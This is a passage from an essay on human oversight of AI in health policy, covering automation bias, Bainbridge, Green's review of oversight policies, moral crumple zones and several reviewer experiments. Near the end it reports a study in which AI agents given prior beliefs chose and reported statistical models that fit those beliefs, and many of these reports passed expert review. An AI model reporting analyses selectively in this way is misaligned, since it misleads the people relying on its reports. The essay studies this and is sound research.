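One of the five reviews in the screening test mentioned earlier had 3,966 records and only 20 eligible studies. At a minute each, one person would need 66 hours to read the abstracts, and two people usually read them. Expert time is scarce in government too. UK officials estimate in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) that analysing replies to about 500 consultations takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million a year, or about 150 days and £40,000 per consultation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said, "No one should be wasting time on something AI can do quicker and better". The government planned to use its Consult tool on major consultations without officials reading every reply, although they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted replies into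 them.

The benefit of automating this work depends on what the experts do instead. An analyst who no longer sorts abstracts could question the 60% figure, which matters far more to the flu decision than excluding another irrelevant abstract. If the ministry cuts the analyst's job, it saves a salary but doesn't improve its decisions.

Official guidance gives managers little help in deciding when to drop a human check. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, examined nine Singaporean documents on health AI and professional ethics. They praise the country's AI guidelines for making users measure how well a tool performs, but note that the guidelines do not explain when full automation is appropriate. Having a professional review every output can cancel the time saved, so they think full automation may be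 justifiable for some tasks, but only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. They were writing about clinical tools, though they say some of their arguments could apply to administration and population health.

### Tasks with a checkable answer and choices without one

The accuracy comparisons above all used tasks whose answers could be checked against a correct one. Policy work includes such tasks, but it also includes choices that can't be checked this way.

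| Task in the flu ministry | What shows whether the result is right |
|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | Decisions by careful human screeners |
| Extracting a number from a study | The study itself |
| Forecasting January's admissions | Hospital records in February |
| Estimating how many admissions the clinics would prevent | Trials, or comparison with similar districts that have no clinics |
| Choosing between the clinics and the antivirals | No record or experiment |

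The ministry can check the forecast, but too late to help with that winter's decision, so it has to rely on the model's record in earlier years. Estimating the clinics' effect is harder, because nobody can observe the same winter both with and without them.

Even a checkable task involves a value judgement, but people can often make that judgement once, in advance. Agarwal and colleagues use a standard rule for decisions with two possible mistakes, a false alarm and a miss. If *p* is the probability that a patient has the condition, the doctor should act when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

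The same rule works for screening. If missing an eligible study is fifty times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, the software should keep every abstract whose probability of being eligible is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The software estimates that probability, the review team chooses the ratio, and no one has to approve each abstract.

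Choosing a policy is different because, as defenders of expert control point out, people disagree about the weights. Even if a flawless model predicted that the clinics would prevent 3,000 admissions, nearly all in cities, and that mobile vaccination teams would prevent 2,600 spread across the country, the ministry would still have to choose between them. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues likewise say that no algorithm can settle conflicts between total benefit and equity. Meehl's formulas had the same limit, since they could predict who would break parole but could not determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison.

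A ministry could invent a score, for example by training a model to match past ministers' decisions, but a high score would then mean only that the model agreed with past ministers. Expert marking has a similar problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians answered treatment questions with no clear right answers, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. Experts had agreed on the marking guide over several rounds. This is good evidence that the model helped physicians give answers that experts approve of, but it doesn't show who is right when those experts and their patients disagree.

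Supporters of automation reasonably reply that people should set the goals and let the machine do the rest. RAND's policy-drafting experiment worked roughly this way, with researchers setting the requirements and the model revising its own drafts to meet them. If the flu ministry published its ranking weights before seeing any options, officials would find it harder to skew the ranking towards a favourite.

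People seldom know all their goals until they see a plan that ignores one. If a health ministry asked an AI system only to minimize flu admissions with 40 million euros, the system might propose that hospitals turn away all but the sickest patients. Admissions would fall without anyone being healthier. The ministry would forbid that, then read the next plan and might notice that it had forgotten about children's lost schooling. A better model would anticipate many of these objections, or ask about them first, but the ministry would still have to read the plan to find out whether it had stated the right goals.

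The patient advocates' complaint also applies to how goals are written. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues warn that patients' comments after a tool is in use cannot correct the value assumptions built into its outcome measures and thresholds.

The division of labour therefore works best for decisions that a health body makes repeatedly, such as which abstracts to keep or which invoices to investigate, because staff can adjust the goals when they see bad results. A ministry that spends its whole winter budget on one plan cannot adjust its goals until the following year.

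## The case that an individual reviewer is a false safeguard

Supporters of automation would drop the human check where the machine does better without it. Other critics, mostly lawyers, psychologists and social scientists, also doubt the reviewer but don't trust the machine either. They argue that requiring someone to approve each output can leave the public worse off, because it makes a health body more willing to use a bad tool.

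Suppose a ministry wants software to decide who qualifies for free flu vaccination at home. It would let the software decide alone only if at most 5% of the decisions were wrong, but it accepts a 15% error rate if an official must approve each decision. The official would have to catch two-thirds of the errors to bring the rate down to 5%. An official who catches one-third leaves 10% of the decisions wrong, twice the rate the ministry would have accepted without a reviewer.

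This argument depends on two claims: that reviewers miss many errors, and that institutions lower their standards because a reviewer is there.

### Bainbridge's argument about watching machines

The classic explanation of why reviewers miss errors comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The remaining work is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

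Taking over from a machine requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when they have to operate it. Knowledge also fades, and people acquire it by making decisions and seeing the results. In 1983, some people already worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

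The operator also needs a feel for the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this feel, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. And because the operator takes over from the machine when something unusual has happened, the job then requires more skill than usual.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

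The last and strongest objection to human review is that the plant installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asked the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the machine's calculations in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, which is an "impossible task" if the plant automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough.

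Some of this applies only loosely to health policy. The person reviewing the flu ministry's five options has days to do it, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. The half-hour limit matters more for an official who approves hundreds of similar eligibility decisions.

Loss of skill is a more serious problem for the ministry. An analyst who no longer sorts abstracts may doubt the 60% vaccine figure only because of ten years spent reading influenza studies, and somebody hired after the software arrived will lack that experience.

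Bainbridge's remedies use up some of the time that automation saves. Operators could do the job by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. If they must check the machine's decisions in detail, the machine has to use a method and speed they can follow, even when a faster method exists. The best machines may require the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice in ordinary work.

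### Green's study of oversight policies

The claim that institutions lower their standards comes mainly from Ben Green of the University of Michigan. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found three forms of oversight.

Twenty of the policies, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can get around such a rule by adding an official who approves everything. Another fourteen policies emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. Green objects that people who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases.

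The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term. They suggest reviewers should be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and consider all the other relevant information. Green found little evidence that the first two improve decisions, and considers the third very hard because people give too much weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

The 41 policies are not a representative sample. Ten of them concern controversial American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, and Green's main examples come from courts, police and welfare offices, not health ministries. But governments still rely heavily on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in current American rules on government AI, from the White House's policy framework to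 new state laws. Spatola, a social psychologist, worries that lawmakers will assume a person is exercising judgement just because one is present.

Green argues that these policies make flawed tools look legitimate, because agencies and software companies can promote a tool as better than human judgement, then answer criticism by pointing out that a human makes the decision. Austria's public employment service, for instance, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When people criticised the algorithm, the service described it as only a second opinion.

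The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a decision is useless, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

Green thinks an agency that doesn't trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve the tool or stop using it. That seems right for a tool with a known high error rate, but it is less convincing for an accurate tool that lacks local facts. The flu ministry can't give its model every fact that might matter, and asking someone who knows the nurses' rosters is an easy way to get some of them. Green also relies on individual cases and doesn't measure how often agencies accept worse tools because a reviewer is present.

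### Testing the oversight before use

Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to publish a written justification before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. Some uses, such as predictive policing, would be prohibited however accurate the tool was. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is, applying a higher standard when the stakes are higher.

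If a decision needs little discretion and the tool has passed rigorous tests, Green would let the tool make most or all of the decision, and warns that too much human involvement could worsen the results. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default and use the tool only if studies show that it helps them. The flu ministry could therefore let a well-tested tool sort abstracts, but would need evidence of a benefit before using one to help choose between the clinics and the antivirals.

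The agency must also test the proposed reviewers. Green suggests running experiments with ordinary people first, then with the officials who will use the tool, and monitoring the officials' overrides once it is in use. The ministry could plant a serious mistake in ten of twenty old evidence summaries and count how many its analysts find. Such testing would be worthwhile for a tool the ministry plans to use for years, but harder to justify for a single winter's plan.

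Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's justification. At the local level, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. This stage could fail the same way as the reviewer it is supposed to replace. A councillor who has twenty minutes to read a long technical report may approve the justification because the experts seem confident.

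### How the reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer who had little chance of preventing an error can still take the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, then at the research institute Data & Society, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person nearest to the technology takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology.

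One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the plane's computer handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Some mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

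Elish objects that designers and managers now have much of the control, while responsibility stays with the pilot. She doesn't claim that the pilots did nothing wrong, or dispute that automation has made flying much safer.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to appear immediately after a well-publicised accident. But Elish's paper relies on a few famous cases, which can't show how common these zones are, and it is more about public blame than legal liability.

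The prospect of blame can also affect the review itself. *Clinician in the loop* (David Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a patient's thyroid lump is harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's finding, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they must document their reasons and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Agreeing with the AI may therefore be safer for the doctor, even when it is worse for the patient. An analyst who rejects a model's first choice might feel similar pressure, though with less risk of a lawsuit.

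The warning about scapegoats also appears in computer science. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how these arrangements fail and concludes that the causes are often outside the reviewer's control. It recommends that British and European law account for this when assigning responsibility.

### Nine reasons to have a person there

Rules that require a reviewer seldom specify the reviewer's role. *Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine possible roles. The examples below apply these roles to health policy.

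| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for circumstances or counter bias | Questioning the 60% vaccine figure |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Ordering vaccine by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Telling a patient why the text reminders have ended |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected with respect | Hearing a patient before refusing treatment |
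| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Answering to parliament |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Signing a form that nobody reads |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Requiring a signature on every refusal |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keeping an analyst's post |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Helping someone through an online application |

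A reviewer can be good at one of these roles and useless at another. A kind and patient official may explain a refusal well without being able to tell whether it was correct. Some roles also conflict, since a reviewer meant to slow the system down will look like a failure to a manager who counts cases per hour. A ministry therefore can't test whether its oversight works until it decides what the oversight is for. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers are currently stand-ins.

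Crootof and colleagues also describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that a machine is bad at something, such as judging context, and add a person who is good at it, without asking how the person and the machine will affect each other's work. Crootof and colleagues want rules for the whole arrangement, including screens, training and workload, like those that already exist for railways and nuclear reactors. They take no position on whether people or machines should decide.

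### The Lancet Viewpoint

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a similar case about health care in a June 2026 Viewpoint, an opinion article in The Lancet. Its summary, reproduced in *Who's really in the loop* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), gives three reasons why human-in-the-loop oversight fails.

First, AI can spread existing inequalities much faster and further than individual clinicians could. Second, a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose an official checks 200 decisions, and four of them concern disabled migrant women. If the tool is wrong about two of the four, the official sees two unrelated mistakes at most. The pattern would show up only if somebody collected the results for thousands of people and compared the groups.

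Third, clinicians lack the time and freedom to question the output properly. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have enormous numbers of patients, oversight that requires someone to be constantly available is unrealistic and may even increase the risk.

They propose three remedies. The first, which they call co-reasoning, is for clinicians to treat the AI as one voice in a discussion. The second is for communities to govern these tools, with the authority to suspend harmful ones. The third is for the law to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

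The Viewpoint argues for these remedies but does not test them, and they are not equally promising. Co-reasoning requires time that the clinicians don't have. Community governance addresses the patient advocates' complaint that experts alone define what counts as a risk, and the power to suspend a tool gives it more force than a consultation. Institutional liability might give a hospital or ministry a financial reason to allow reviewers more time, though the institution could buy insurance instead.

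### Replies to the critics

One reply is that weak review may still be better than none. Michigan used the MIDAS system to detect unemployment benefit fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that the reviewers probably helped.

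Green could answer that no agency should run a system that falsely accuses people 44% of the time, and that reviewers make it easier to keep one running. The reviewers help if Michigan would have used MIDAS anyway, but do harm if it would otherwise have switched the system off.

Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, also defends human oversight in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), and points to evidence that child welfare staff overruled many incorrect risk scores. Walter wrongly cites Green as someone who would abandon human oversight altogether. Both want tests before a health body relies on a reviewer. If the reviewer fails, Walter would limit or prohibit the human review, while Green would usually keep the tool out of the decision, unless it was trustworthy enough to work mostly alone.

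Another reply is that institutions act only through people. A particular person at a ministry has to read the test report or switch off the tool. If responsibility belongs to "the institution", each official may be able to blame another. Elish herself mentions this "problem of many hands", a term she takes from Helen Nissenbaum, and accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be accountable to society in the same way.

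However, this reply doesn't show that the person should be the reviewer. That person could be the official who bought the tool, set the reviewers' workload and had the power to stop using it. Crootof and colleagues would also accept holding a reviewer responsible for the final decision if the reviewer had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a 2026 commentary that lists similar conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. A health body can provide all of these, but they cost money, and health bodies often buy such tools to save money.

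### Where the three views part

The case for expert control, the case for automation and the case against the individual reviewer give different answers to four questions:

1. Do reviewers catch errors? Defenders of expert control count on it when they want a virologist to check the vaccine figure. Bainbridge gives reasons to expect that reviewers will often fail, especially when errors are rare.
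2. Does review improve the result? Someone who catches several errors can still make things worse by changing more outputs that were right. Supporters of automation expect this wherever the machine is clearly more accurate.
3. Can better design repair the weaknesses of review? Walter and the Duke commentary are hopeful. Green expects some improvement, but argues that even perfect review can't justify a tool that an agency should never have adopted.
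4. Can a signature carry accountability? Defenders of expert control want an identifiable person to answer for each decision. Elish's cases suggest that a signature can also hide who was really in control, so the answer depends on whether the person who signed could have refused.

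## Whether reviewers catch errors in controlled experiments

Whether reviewers catch errors is the easiest of the four questions to test, because a researcher can plant an error and count who corrects it. Several teams have run such experiments since 2020 with doctors, teachers, police officers, bankers and civil servants, but none tested people choosing a health policy. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers use "automation bias" to mean different things.

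### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

One of the clearest failures comes from a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* by Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues. The researchers gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. The physicians could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

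Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with correct advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

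Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians given flawed advice got about 62% of the flawed cases right.

However, some of that drop may not be automation bias. The comparison group received correct answers, so a physician who spotted every error and ignored the bad advice would still have had less help. If physicians working alone would get 75% of these cases right, the bad advice lowered accuracy by 13 points, and the rest of the gap is the benefit that the other group got from good advice. If they would get only 62% right alone, the bad advice did no harm. The trial had no group without AI, so its results fit either possibility.

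The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time every physician received errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and an accuracy rating for the case at hand, with a coloured traffic light. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

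This is encouraging, but the physicians had help. The rating for each case was the average from three language models of different families, which had already flagged the doubtful recommendations. These errors may also have been easy for the models to detect, because a researcher wrote them and the models had no particular reason to share them. Models that learned a real error from the same texts may all miss it.

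### When other evidence contradicts the advice

Dutch participants in a different kind of experiment were much more willing to reject an algorithm's advice. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to imagine sitting on the board of a secondary school that could keep only two of three new teachers. Ordinary citizens do sit on such boards in the Netherlands. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score out of ten for predicted performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written assessment. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

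Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert when the same evidence contradicts both, and found none. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the algorithm gave the scores, compared with 11.9% when the consultants did. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. About four in five participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment.

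But the task had no correct answer, so the result doesn't show that people catch errors. Someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy could reasonably have followed the score. A supporter of automation might even cite the result as evidence that people reject good advice.

The second experiment also tested *selective adherence*, or following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname.

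This evidence is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, and most of it came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They dismissed El Amrani 12.9% of the time and her Dutch-named equivalent 6.2%. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance, but the experiment gives little reason to think that algorithms make prejudice worse than human advice does.

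In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants did the opposite. They followed the lowest score less often when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from consultants (8.6%). Those of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often (5.0%) than the one with the Dutch surname (8.3%).

The survey's timing probably affected the results. The researchers ran it in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, reluctance to follow an algorithm was small enough to be due to chance.

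The scandal is in some ways better evidence about human review than the survey. Tax officials checked the flagged applications by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority found that their investigations were discriminatory too.

Selective adherence also appeared among officials who deal directly with the public. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, showed 124 Dutch police officers a realistic mock system that recommended how to fence off the area around a crime. Each officer worked through up to three cases, giving 294 observations. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and trusted the others less. Explaining the system's reasoning made no difference.

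The finding about trust is more informative than the finding about behaviour, because an officer who ignores the machine will still appear to follow it whenever the two agree. The trust finding suggests that reviewers are good at catching errors that surprise them. An official in the flu ministry who already favours the evening clinics would probably question a summary that wrongly ranked them last, but might accept an equally mistaken one that ranked them first.

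### Warnings, labels and known bias

One easy remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested this on people without medical training. Participants decided whether images of tissue showed an invented disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. People can do this almost perfectly without help. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was right about 50 of them. The ten images it got wrong all had the same 60–40 split between the two colours.

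In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the AI. Those told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made mistakes on 13% of the ten misleading images. The error rate was 20% among those told that 80% were correct, and 29% among those told nothing about its accuracy. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 198 adults, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors from about 30% to 17%.

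The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants, and added a group that worked without the AI.

| Group | Errors on the misleading images, with AI advice on screen | Errors on similar images after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, with AI | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned, with AI | 35% | 24% |
| Warned, no AI at any stage | 4% (no advice shown) | 6% |

This time the warning hardly helped while the advice was on the screen. It may have helped a little afterwards, when some participants kept making the AI's mistake without its advice, but the difference (15% with the warning, 24% without) could also be due to chance. People with AI often followed its advice even though more than four in five of them said they had noticed errors, and their estimate of the error rate, about 20%, was close to the true 17%.

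The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave professionals a more specific warning. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

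The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared among those with the fair model, while those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians. These reviewers knew about the bias and could reject the advice, but on average their choices still reflected some of the bias.

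However, even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and contrast it with automation bias. Yet advice that people usually disregard can still shift the overall result if it sways a few decisions in every hundred.

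The generic model was also unfair rather than inaccurate. In the researchers' own checks, it predicted performance better than the fair model (about 92% against 85%), so anyone who cared only about the payment had no reason to resist it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight should move from individuals to an integrated system, with clear rules for overrides and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The experiment supports the doubts about oversight by individuals, but it did not test an integrated system.

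Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, changed only the supposed source of an error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with each of its five answers marked right or wrong. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. The correct grade was 8 in the version with four right answers and 2 in the version with only one. The teachers then gave their own grade.

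When the existing grade was too harsh, the teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points from the correct grade if the existing one was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjustment, the distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the existing grade was too generous, the average distance was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

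The 22% is only 0.3 of a point on a ten-point scale. The larger problem is that teachers corrected too little under both labels. The existing grade was three points off, and they removed only about half of that error when the grade was too harsh and little more than a third when it was too generous, although the answer list showed them what the grade should be. *Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen first, probably explains much of this. Some teachers may also have applied their own standards, since a few commented that they take illness or family circumstances into account. No group graded the exercise without seeing a grade first, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

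Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is shaky because they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, and the teachers gave those ratings after grading. *AI blind spot*, a summary from Monash Business School, part of a co-author's university, highlights that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons because some differences between subgroups are uncertain.

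### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team compared and how a participant could have known that the advice was wrong.

| Experiment | What contradicted the advice | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani trial of 2025 | The physician's own knowledge and reference sources | Flawed or correct AI advice |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A personnel officer's written assessment | Algorithm or consultants as the source |
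| Selten and colleagues | The officer's own intuition | Advice that matched or conflicted with it |
| Vicente and Matute | The image itself | Warning, no warning or no AI |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | A statement that the model could discriminate | Fair AI, generic AI or no AI |
| Goulas and colleagues | A list of right and wrong answers | AI or colleague as the source |

Someone who believes every number would show no automation bias in the Dutch school experiments, because they would believe the consultants as readily as the algorithm. The Greek teachers who saw an overly generous grade behaved somewhat like this. They left most of the error in place, and the label made little difference. For a health ministry that wants to know whether its analysts will correct a wrong vaccine figure, it hardly matters whether they would trust a colleague's wrong figure equally.

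The form of the contradiction probably matters too. Participants on the imaginary school board could reject the score by siding with another person's opinion, shown in the same table. Teachers and people classifying images also had the evidence in front of them but had to draw the conclusion themselves, and the physicians had to come up with a different diagnosis. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied how strongly the written assessment contradicted the score, and it made no clear difference, so having a second opinion may matter more than how strong it is. This is only a guess, since nobody has run the same task with and without a second opinion.

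Expertise does not seem to be enough to catch errors. Physicians with AI training accepted wrong diagnoses, and the people classifying images already had all the skill their task required. But none of these experiments gave experts and novices the same task under similar conditions. The closest comparison is between Dutch citizens and civil servants, but the benefits scandal became front-page news between the two surveys.

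There is even less evidence about the effect of time pressure, since none of the teams compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. The physicians had about twelve minutes per case, which is more than many officials have for an eligibility decision. The image classifiers spent less than ten seconds per image. In the third experiment, those with AI made more errors in the second half of the assisted stage than in the first, which fits Bainbridge's warning about repetitive monitoring.

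The source of the advice had no consistent effect either. Citizens treated advice from algorithms and consultants the same way, civil servants trusted the algorithm less, and teachers corrected a harsh error less when it came from an AI. Attitudes to AI evidently depend on the setting and on recent news, so a result from 2021 may not hold for the same officials today.

### Sound analyses that reach opposite conclusions

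In all of these experiments, participants could in principle have found something wrong, but a policy analysis can mislead even when each step is defensible.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents analyse real survey data on four disputed questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, they gave 20 agents a short statement of belief supporting the claim and 20 agents one opposing it, and told all 40 to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

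The agents' findings tended to match their existing beliefs. On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions from the same data. They still did so, though the gap was smaller, after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's attitudes.

In the logs, two agents got almost the same result, a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated it as a finding, while the other decided that differences between countries had probably distorted it and added a correction. Both responses are defensible. Agents also tended to choose a final model that suited their beliefs.

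The researchers then asked people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field to review 40 of the 160 reports, with three reviewers for each report. The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a typical publication and did not know that an AI had done the work. For 31 of the 40 reports, at least two of the three reviewers found no major methodological error. These 31 included reports from both sides of each question.

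Deference to machines can't explain this result, since the reviewers thought they were judging ordinary research. But their agreement with each other was only 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the 31 reports may have had real faults that two of the three reviewers missed, and a different panel might have passed a different set.

Even a perfect reviewer could not have solved the main problem, which is that the same data can be analysed in many reasonable ways. Suppose the flu ministry tried evening clinics in a few districts last winter and asks an agent whether they reduced admissions. The agent has to decide what counts as a flu admission, which other districts to compare, which earlier winters to include and what to adjust for. If each of these four decisions has three reasonable options, there are 81 possible analyses.

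Suppose the clinics had no effect. At the usual 5% threshold, an average of about four of the 81 analyses would still show a statistically significant effect, and about two of those would favour the clinics. If the agent reports one of these two, a reviewer can confirm that the definitions are sensible, the code runs and the arithmetic is right. The result is still misleading, because nearly all the other analyses did not support it and the report omits them. Reading the report more carefully would not help, because it would look the same if all 81 analyses had agreed.

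Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this problem, the *m-value*. It is twice the share of analyses, in a large set that has passed a methodological review, that gave a result at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. The share is doubled to allow for extreme results in either direction. If two of the 81 flu analyses gave a result at least as favourable as the reported one, the m-value would be 2 × 2/81, or about 0.05.

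For the immigration question, the set contained 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review. About 71% showed a negative effect, and most of the rest showed a positive one. Of the analyses that human research teams had reported from the same data, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical of the whole set, so selective reporting is not limited to AI.

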